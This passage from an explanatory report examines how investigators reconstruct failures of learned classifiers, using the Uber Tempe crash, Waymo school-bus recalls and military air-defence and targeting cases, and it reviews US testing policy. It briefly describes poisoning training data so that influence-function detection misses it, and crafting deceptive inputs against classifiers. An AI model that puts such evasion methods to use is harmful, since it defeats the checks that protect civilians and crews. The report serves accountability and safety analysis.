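| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions, losing the evidence that the woman was crossing the road. It treated an object labeled "other" as stationary and expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to travel along that lane. The NTSB could explain these steps because people had written the rules that produced them.

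The report explains the labels less well. One passage attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. Another says the system could identify pedestrians but would not assume they meant to cross the road outside a crosswalk. The missing crosswalk therefore better explains why the system predicted the wrong path than why it gave her the wrong label.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to suppress hard braking for one second, because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. This precaution made a false negative more dangerous, because the car neither braked hard nor alerted the driver during that second. Uber had also decided that the car should not brake hard if braking could only soften a collision, so when the second ended, the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car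 hit the woman at 39 mph.

The safety driver was supposed to intervene, but she had spent 34 per cent of the driving time looking down towards where she had put her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

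The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one the previous autumn and seldom checked the recordings of its drivers. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's drug-impaired decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The criticism of the driver is fair, but Uber's design gave her no warning during the one second when it most relied on her to act.

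### Preserving the model and replaying the event

Investigators need the exact model, the code that prepares its inputs, and every threshold and setting. They also need the raw sensor data, because a stored track may already contain errors from earlier processing. Investigators can show that nobody has altered the model by calculating its hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone edits the file. The hash identifies the model that was running only if the weapon logged it at the time.

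In the Tempe case, NTSB investigators recorded the software version and asked Uber to play back the sensor data, which they used to build the timeline. They also checked the car's movements against data from Volvo, the car's manufacturer. The Volvo data was good corroboration for the speed and braking, but the object labels came only from Uber's system.

Even a full replay of the saved sensor data through the saved model may not reproduce the original output exactly, because parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Sensor messages may also arrive in a different order. If a system labels anything scoring above 0.80 a missile, a shift from 0.801 to 0.799 changes the label. Investigators should repeat the replay and report the scores as well as the labels.

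Running the event through newer software tests whether the revised system can handle it. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 version, which identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had been changing several parts of the system, and its engineers knew which crash they needed to prevent. The simulation is some evidence that the revised system could handle this crash, but it does not explain why the old one mislabelled her.

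### Finding the stage that failed

Suppose a ship's learned classifier gives a returning friendly jet a missile score of 0.83, just above the 0.80 threshold, and the captain fires. To find which stage introduced the error, investigators can correct the output of one stage and rerun the later ones. If the tracker recorded 500 knots but the jet's flight recorder shows 300, they rerun the classifier with 300. If the score then falls to 0.20, the false label depended on the tracker's mistake.

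| Stage | What investigators do | What would suggest a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Compare raw data with another sensor | The raw position or speed is wrong |
| Tracker | Compare the track with the raw data | The raw data are right but the track is wrong |
| Classifier | Enter a correct track | The label is still "missile" |
| Threshold | Count both kinds of error at other settings | A higher threshold avoids many false alarms and misses few missiles |
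| Display | Rebuild the screen | A score of 0.83 looks the same as 0.99 |
| Person | Compare recorded actions with the screen, as the Vincennes tapes partly allowed | The person had time to see contrary evidence but did not use it |

This method is most reliable when the stages are separate. Some learned systems go directly from sensor data to a recommendation, so investigators have no track to correct. Several stages can also fail together. In Tempe, a consistently correct label, a rule that kept the tracking history, or an attentive driver might each have prevented the death.

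### Testing for distribution shift

The jet may have been unlike the examples in the training data. Suppose the classifier mislabels 10 per cent of low, descending jets and 0.1 per cent of other aircraft. If low, descending jets made up 2 per cent of the aircraft in the training data, the overall error rate on that data would be about 0.3 per cent. Near an aircraft carrier, where they might make up 40 per cent of aircraft, the same model would have an error rate of about 4 per cent.

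Investigators can test whether tracks recorded in use differ from the original training tracks by training a second program to tell them apart. If it gets about 50 per cent right on equal numbers of new examples from each set, it has found no difference. If it gets 95 per cent right, the sets differ, though perhaps only in harmless radar noise. Investigators also need to compare error rates for particular groups, such as low-flying jets. For a single event, they can look up the most similar training examples and check whether people labelled them correctly.

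Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Such crossings were therefore foreseeable, but that does not establish how often they appeared in the training data.

### Altering the input

Investigators can also change the input to see what changes the label. For the jet, they might lower the recorded speed in small steps, then restore it and raise the height, then change both. If the label changes only when they alter the speed, speed probably mattered in this case. The altered track must still be physically possible, because how the classifier labels an impossible aircraft may reveal little about how it labels a real one.

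Investigators can try to get a similar answer without testing every change by using feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the label. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to very small changes in the inputs, while a method called SHAP averages the effect of including an input across many combinations of the others. For a camera image, the result is often a saliency map, which highlights the supposedly important areas.

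The usual check, described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is to remove the highest-scoring inputs and measure how much the output changes. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, did this with seven methods on a classifier of breast scans, and the result depended on how they removed parts of the image. When they kept those parts out of the model's calculations, the best methods scored 0.34, against 0.51 for a random ranking (lower is better). When they painted the parts black, the best scored 0.35 and the random ranking 0.36, probably because the black patches made the images unlike those the model had learned from.

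Most of the maps highlighted the tumour in malignant cases, but the methods' test scores differed substantially. A map that highlights a jet's wings could also look sensible without showing what the classifier used. Poolpol and colleagues tested only one medical model, which classified 57 per cent of cases correctly, so their ranking of the methods may not apply to a radar or a military camera.

Research on language models also gives reason for caution. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attribution scores for 116 internal features with the measured effects of changing those features. SHAP's estimates of importance had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, where 1 would be perfect agreement. SHAP was almost no help in predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

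Running several attribution methods may not settle which features mattered. *XAI-Units* (2025) notes that methods can disagree and that there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) cites a proof that, without stronger assumptions about the model, even a large positive score does not establish that a feature mattered. Attribution is therefore useful for choosing which changes to test, but an inquiry should give more weight to the results of those tests.

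### Searching the training data

The error may have come from the training data. Perhaps someone labelled several low jets as missiles, or every low, fast object in the data happened to be a missile. The most direct test is to remove the suspect examples, retrain the model and replay the event. Doing this for every possible subset is impractical. According to *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025), retraining methods typically need tens of thousands of retrainings to produce reliable results.

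Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. For a training example *z* and the false label *q*, the score is

*I*(*z*, *q*) = *g*(*q*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*z*)

Here *g* lists how the error on an item would change if each of the model's internal numbers changed slightly. *H* describes how the slope of the average training error changes around the finished model. A high score predicts that, without *z*, the model would have been less likely to produce the false label.

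The formula assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the error, which neural networks rarely reach. Developers also have to approximate *H*, because the full calculation is too large. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions are often imprecise and tend to underestimate the effect of removing data, even in simple models. It also describes a way to poison training data that detection based on influence functions would miss, which could matter if an enemy had tampered with the data. The paper's modified version of influence functions detected the poisoning.

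Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the training examples a language model learned from. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a chosen grammatical pattern, and another on the same data with all those sentences removed. This let them check that the first model had learned the pattern from those sentences before testing whether influence functions could find them. They ran a similar test with facts.

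The examples that scored highly were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact in question. Results varied with the subject, the method and the size of the model. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 results in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study, an ordinary keyword search was better at finding such examples.

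For the jet, investigators could use influence scores and a plain search for similar tracks to find suspect training tracks, then retrain the classifier with and without them. They should repeat this several times because, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, the starting values and the order of the examples are random, so training twice on the same data can produce different models. If the false label disappears in nine of ten models trained without the suspect tracks but in only one of ten trained with them, the tracks probably contributed. If it disappears in about half of both groups, there is little evidence that they did.

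### Failure rates and repairs

To estimate how often the classifier would fail in similar conditions, investigators need more than one replay. They can run the classifier on recorded tracks of low, descending jets whose identities they know. If it mislabels 40 of 400 tracks, the error rate is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 13 per cent. The interval accounts for chance, but not for unrepresentative tracks or for several tracks coming from the same flight.

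Even if a classifier makes no errors in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. Investigators would need about 61,500 such trials without an error to rule out a rate as high as Patriot's in 2003, which was roughly one per 20,500 friendly sorties.

Simulation can provide more cases. Volvo simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off. It ran 20 variations in the pedestrian's speed and angle. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and the variations were not a random sample of pedestrians, so the system would not necessarily prevent 85 per cent of such crashes.

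After retraining a classifier, developers should run the old and new versions on the same large set of cases to find any new errors as well as the corrected ones. If the old version made 50 errors and the new one makes 30, retraining may have corrected 40 errors and introduced 20, and some of the new ones may be more dangerous than those it corrected.

A recent driverless-car inquiry shows how a software change can introduce an error. In August 2025 the robotaxi operator Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while its red lights were still flashing, because the software had inferred that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo gave this account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The report does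 not specify how much of the new method was learned.

The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo identified the cause in October and installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It recalled the software for 3,067 vehicles in December and reported no collisions.

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, but the immediate cause was different. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and sent a query to a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Investigators who replayed the event without this exchange would have missed a vital part of the explanation.

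In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the correction had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo installed it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The correction may have fixed the August fault while leaving other causes in place. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Near the start of the inquiry, Philip Koopman, who writes about driverless-car safety, wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

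### What systems have to record

NHTSA's demands on Waymo are a good guide to the records that such an investigation needs. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked for:

- the exact hardware and software version in use at each incident;
- video starting at least 30 seconds before the event;
- the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users, synchronised with the video;
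- video of any help from a remote worker;
- an explanation of each decision that led to a collision or possible traffic violation;
- every relevant design change since March 2020, with its date and reason.

Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not comply. But the demands came after incidents, so the company could supply only what it had already recorded.

Public military requirements are much less specific. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted a "traceability" principle for AI. Brookings describes it as requiring that relevant personnel understand the technology and that its data and methods be open to audit. The principle does not specify which sensor data a weapon must save, how long the military must keep old models or whether every label needs a recorded score. Contracts and classified rules may be stricter. If the military kept only tracks and labels, investigators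 could establish when the system labeled a friendly jet a missile, but they could not replay the original sensor data to find out why.

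## Which findings carry over to learned classifiers

Armed forces increasingly use learned classifiers to label threats. The main findings from the six cases all still apply to these classifiers at least in part, but some matter more, and some of the old remedies work less well.

| Finding from the older cases | With a learned classifier | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A warning needs an independent check | Stronger | A second model may repeat the first one's errors |
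| When real threats are rare, many alarms are false | Unchanged | The arithmetic is the same whatever produces the label |
| Training shapes how far crews trust a system | Unchanged | The trust is a habit of people, not of software |
| Crews need to hear about faults found in tests | Stronger | No written rule reveals the faults |
| Old data can produce a false label | Stronger for training data, weaker for records | Training examples also age, but software can recheck records |
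| Short deadlines prevent checking | Unchanged in air defence, possibly weaker in planning | Faster software can free time for checks |

### The six older findings

NORAD's officers caught false warnings by checking data that had bypassed the faulty equipment. A similar check today, running a second model and comparing the labels, is weaker than it looks because both models can make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions.

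Mixing models helps somewhat. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study of AI-written software in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It also warns that vendors train on overlapping data, so buying from two companies is weak evidence of independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make similar mistakes, which suggests that the problem may not disappear as models improve. All this evidence comes from language models, and radar classifiers may behave differently. Still, an IFF reply or a call to the air base is a better check on a radar classifier than another radar classifier, because it uses different evidence.

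The effect of low base rates applies equally to learned classifiers. If anything, it is easier to overlook with them, because they usually attach a confidence score to each label, and a crew may read "90 per cent" as already accounting for how rare missiles are.

Findings about trust also largely carry over. The West Point cadets responded to an AI adviser about as they did to a human one, and took account of how well tested it was. But experience with one version of a system can mislead people about another. In their Georgetown study, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which drivers who first used a more capable automated car carried their trust over to less capable ones. When Tesla changed the driver-assistance software in two million cars in December 2023, it gave drivers no training, only a written summary they could ignore. A missile crew that receives a new classifier overnight could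 be in the same position.

The Army knew from tests that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but its training did not cover the problem. Trainers could have warned the crew in one sentence that a jet descending towards them might appear as an anti-radiation missile. An engineer could have worked that out from Patriot's written limits without a test. A learned classifier's weaknesses appear only when somebody measures its errors on particular groups of objects, so crews depend entirely on testers to find them and pass them on. Those warnings may also no longer apply once the classifier is updated.

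With a learned classifier, stale data can enter through the training examples as well as through the records. The record of the Minab school was years out of date, but a reviewer could have asked when it was last updated. A learned classifier blends examples of many ages into its internal numbers, so its output has no date for a reviewer to check. However, software that compares old records with recent images could catch errors like the one at Minab, and Palantir's later addition to Maven is supposed to do this.

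A crew has the same few seconds to respond to an incoming missile no matter which software classifies it. But in target planning, software saves time that planners can use either to check targets or to attack more of them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a revised US targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI is expected to "increase the tempo of operations". If commanders use the saved time to attack more targets, reviewers will still have too little time to check them.

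### One model in every battery

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when several organisations use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) gives the example of a loan applicant whom every bank rejects because all the banks use the same model. Applying to another bank offers far less protection than it seems to. A friendly jet flying past five batteries with the same classifier is in a similar position, except that it is in danger if even one of them fires.

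This problem partly predates learned classifiers. Before the Hornet shootdown, two Patriot batteries with the same radar and software both reported the same false missile. Learned classifiers extend the problem to systems from different makers that were trained on similar data. Shared software also lets developers correct an error in every battery at once, but whether that is a net benefit depends on how quickly they find the error.

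### Confidence scores

A classifier is well calibrated if the labels it gives with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A less accurate classifier that reports low confidence can be safer than a more accurate one that nearly always reports high confidence, because the crew knows when to check the label.

The best-known military example of an overconfident classifier is an experimental US Air Force targeting program. Military Times reports that in 2021 it was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

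Newer work on overhead images is more encouraging. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compared models that combine ordinary photographs with radar images to label each part of a scene. It measured accuracy minus confidence, so a negative result means overconfidence. The Air Force program would have scored about −65 percentage points on this measure. Several recent models stayed close to zero overall, so poor calibration is not inevitable, and the paper's own model was the most stable in cloudy scenes. However, older models did much worse, and cloud cover tests a model far less severely than an enemy would.

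Calibration can also fail simply because the base rate changes. If the two kinds of object otherwise look the same in training and in use, the correction is

odds in use = odds given by the score × (missiles per aircraft in use ÷ missiles per aircraft in training)

Suppose developers train a classifier on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft, and it gives a track a missile score of 0.90, or odds of 9 to 1. If the sky has one missile for every 1,000 aircraft, the odds become 9 to 1,000, and the chance that the track is a missile is about 0.9 per cent, though the display may still show 0.90. Engineers can easily correct the score if they know how many missiles are flying, but nobody knows that at the start of an attack.

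### Changes with each update

Two versions of a classifier can get similar test scores and still behave differently in use. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues demonstrated this with radar images of military vehicles in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). The researchers, mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, trained the same design 50 times on simulated images, varying only the random starting values and other chance elements of training.

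On real images from familiar viewing angles, the 50 models averaged between 70 and 87 per cent. On real images from a steeper angle, about 30 degrees above the horizontal, they ranged from 11 to 96 per cent. The team examined four of the models closely:

| Model | Correct, familiar angles | Correct, steeper angle |
|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 26% |
| B | 80% | 68% |
| C | 81% | 45% |
| D | 87% | 81% |

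A tester who had only the familiar images would have slightly preferred C to B, but C was much worse at the steeper angle. The steeper set had just 114 images of two kinds of vehicle, so the exact figures mean little. Real updates often start from the previous version, which should make the changes smaller. But the spread is large enough to show why a good test result for version 1 is limited evidence about version 2.

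A system might compensate by warning its crew when an image is unfamiliar. Rainey and colleagues tried this by flagging images whose internal representations were far from those of the training images. They had trained the models on simulated images with heavy added noise, so the clean versions looked unfamiliar. Model B flagged 92 per cent of the clean images but labelled 92 per cent of the flagged ones correctly. At the steeper angle, it flagged 89 per cent and labelled 68 per cent of those correctly. A crew would have seen nearly the same number of warnings in both cases.

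The flags carried some information, since all four models made more mistakes on flagged images than on the rest when tested on real images from familiar angles. Rainey and colleagues still conclude that this kind of flag cannot replace measuring accuracy, and their results support that conclusion.

### Inputs designed to deceive

Armies have long used decoys, jamming and camouflage, which fool rule-based systems and people as well as learned classifiers. Learned classifiers add a new weakness, because an enemy with a copy of one, or with a similar one, can try thousands of small changes to an object's appearance until the label changes. The change that works may mean nothing to a human observer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that changes that fool one learned model can also fool another, so adding more models is an incomplete defence.

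An enemy could cause false positives by making harmless objects look hostile, to waste missiles or provoke an attack on civilians. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of how software recognises targets in radar images, still lists resistance to deceptive inputs and jamming among the field's goals, along with few false alarms and reliable performance in unseen conditions. Automatic targeting already struggles with ordinary camouflage. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that it finds less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

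### The 60 per cent figure for Maven

Press reports after the Minab strike often repeated that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. They put Maven's accuracy in bad weather or poor visibility at less than 30 per cent. Military Times traces these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. The figures were at least two years old when writers applied them to the 2026 war, and Maven's software had changed since. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a newer figure.

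Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an older, higher accuracy figure from Defense One, which reported that an early algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week into its first combat trials. The two figures may cover different objects, sensors and conditions, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Maven got worse.

Neither figure gives the rate of false positives. A program that recognises 60 of 100 tanks might mistake one tractor in 10,000 for a tank, or one in ten. To judge the risk to civilians, outsiders would need the false positive rate separately for each kind of object and each kind of weather.

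### Three million trials without an error

Suppose that the military wants a classifier to mislabel fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million. The 3/*n* bound comes from the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ if each has a chance *p* of an error. Setting that to 5 per cent gives the bound:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Testers need about three million trials without an error to bring the bound down to one in a million, which would take 82 years at 100 test flights a day. With one error, they need about 4.7 million trials.

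Testers could try to reach the total by counting every radar look at an aircraft as a trial. But if the classifier gets one look right, it will probably get the next one right too, because the aircraft, the weather and the radar are the same. With *m* looks per flight and a correlation *ρ* between them, the trials are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Take three million looks from 3,000 flights, with 1,000 looks each. With a correlation of only 0.1, they are worth about 30,000 independent trials, and the bound is one in 10,000. If every look at a flight gives the same label, the bound is one in 1,000.

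Flights can also be related, for instance if they all take place at one desert range in clear weather. In war, errors may also cluster because an enemy who finds a weakness will exploit it repeatedly. The count applies only to the version tested, so testers may need to collect much of the evidence again after a substantial update.

Simulation can supply millions of cases cheaply, but the results may not transfer to real images, so three million simulated successes would mostly be evidence of how a model performs in simulation. Rainey and colleagues' models averaged 94 per cent accuracy on clean simulated images and 79 per cent on real images of the same vehicles at the same angles, which means the error rate more than tripled.

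No realistic test programme can prove such a low error rate in advance. The military can combine tests under the most dangerous conditions with records of errors and near misses in use, and keep an independent check so that safety does not depend on the classifier alone.

### Rules on testing and human judgement

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define how much is appropriate. It does not require a person to approve every shot, though it is commonly believed to. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and sets out how to get one approved.

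Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before use. Weapons are exempt if an operator supervises them, they defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or mass attacks, and they target objects and not people. This exemption appears to cover much of what Patriot and Aegis do in automatic mode. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a review.

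Even for exempt weapons, the Department of Defense requires realistic testing, retesting after changes, and monitoring for changes in the environment that call for more tests. These requirements fit learned classifiers well, but the department's directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and leaves others to set the thresholds. A modified weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms or intended use differ "substantially" from what officials approved, and it is unclear whether retraining on new data would count.

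The directive also covers weapon systems but not other software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that in Iran, AI was already automating or advising on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon. A planning tool like Maven can shape an attack even when a person selects every target, so stricter rules for autonomous weapons might not have affected the Minab strike.

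The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and a review every year thereafter. It also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December. Annual review makes sense for software that changes this quickly, but the memorandum is mainly meant to speed up adoption. A week after it was signed, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth with concern that a rapid revision could leave less time for testing.

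Meanwhile, the office that oversees this testing has shrunk. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered DOT&E down to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, arguing that some of its work was redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the results:

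| | Before the order | After |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programmes overseen | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) |

GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The Army did have test results for Patriot, although it ignored them.

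A memo that Hegseth signed in September 2026 speeds up approval of counter-drone systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commands must use one another's test results, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. These rules are sensible for a radio or a launcher. For a learned classifier, a move from a desert base to a coastal city could be a material change even if the software stays the same, and reviewers will need to treat it as one.

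The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed stricter rules, which Liang (2026) describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. They would write the review process into law and require weapons to record the data and logic behind target selection. They would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which could supply the missing counts of errors that crews caught. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, though the Senate bill relies on that office to carry out its testing rules.

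Other governments use similar language. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, lists Britain's "appropriate human oversight", NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the "meaningful human control" that 42 states supported in September 2025. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, but Just Security reports that talks have fallen short, partly because states disagree about definitions. These phrases don't specify what a person must know before approving an attack. The people who approved the Minab strike exercised judgement, but they relied on an incorrect record.

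### Could learned systems make fewer false alarms?

The White House memorandum asserts that AI can help "minimize harm to civilians", and there is a reasonable technical case for this. A learned classifier could use the track's whole history and the detailed shape of the echo, which might let it distinguish jets from missiles where Patriot's written limits failed to. The software would also not be affected by the stress that may have led the Vincennes crew to report a dive.

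The available data also suit this use. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles over Iraq, so developers could collect plenty of examples of friendly jets. They have far fewer recordings of enemy missiles, particularly new ones. A classifier should therefore be better at recognising ordinary friendly traffic than at identifying an unfamiliar weapon, though a damaged jet or a new type of aircraft could still confuse it.

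The case against learned classifiers also rests on their dependence on data. Their accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change, their scores may not reveal the drop, and every unit can make the same mistake. Militaries could also respond to a better classifier by giving people less time or authority to check it, and so lose the benefit. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times have strong reasons to want automation, but all of them left the final decision to strike to a person.

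A classifier that can only question or cancel an engagement that other evidence already supports cannot add false positives, though it can let an attacker through. In the earlier example, the speed rule flagged ten missiles and 50 aircraft. A learned check that rejects 80 per cent of the aircraft and 2 per cent of the missiles would leave about ten of each, so half of the alarms would be real instead of one in six. But these 50 are the fast aircraft that most resemble missiles, so the check may reject fewer of them. If it rejects only 40 per cent, 30 remain, and about one alarm in four is real. That is still an improvement if the defenders can accept the missiles it wrongly rejects.
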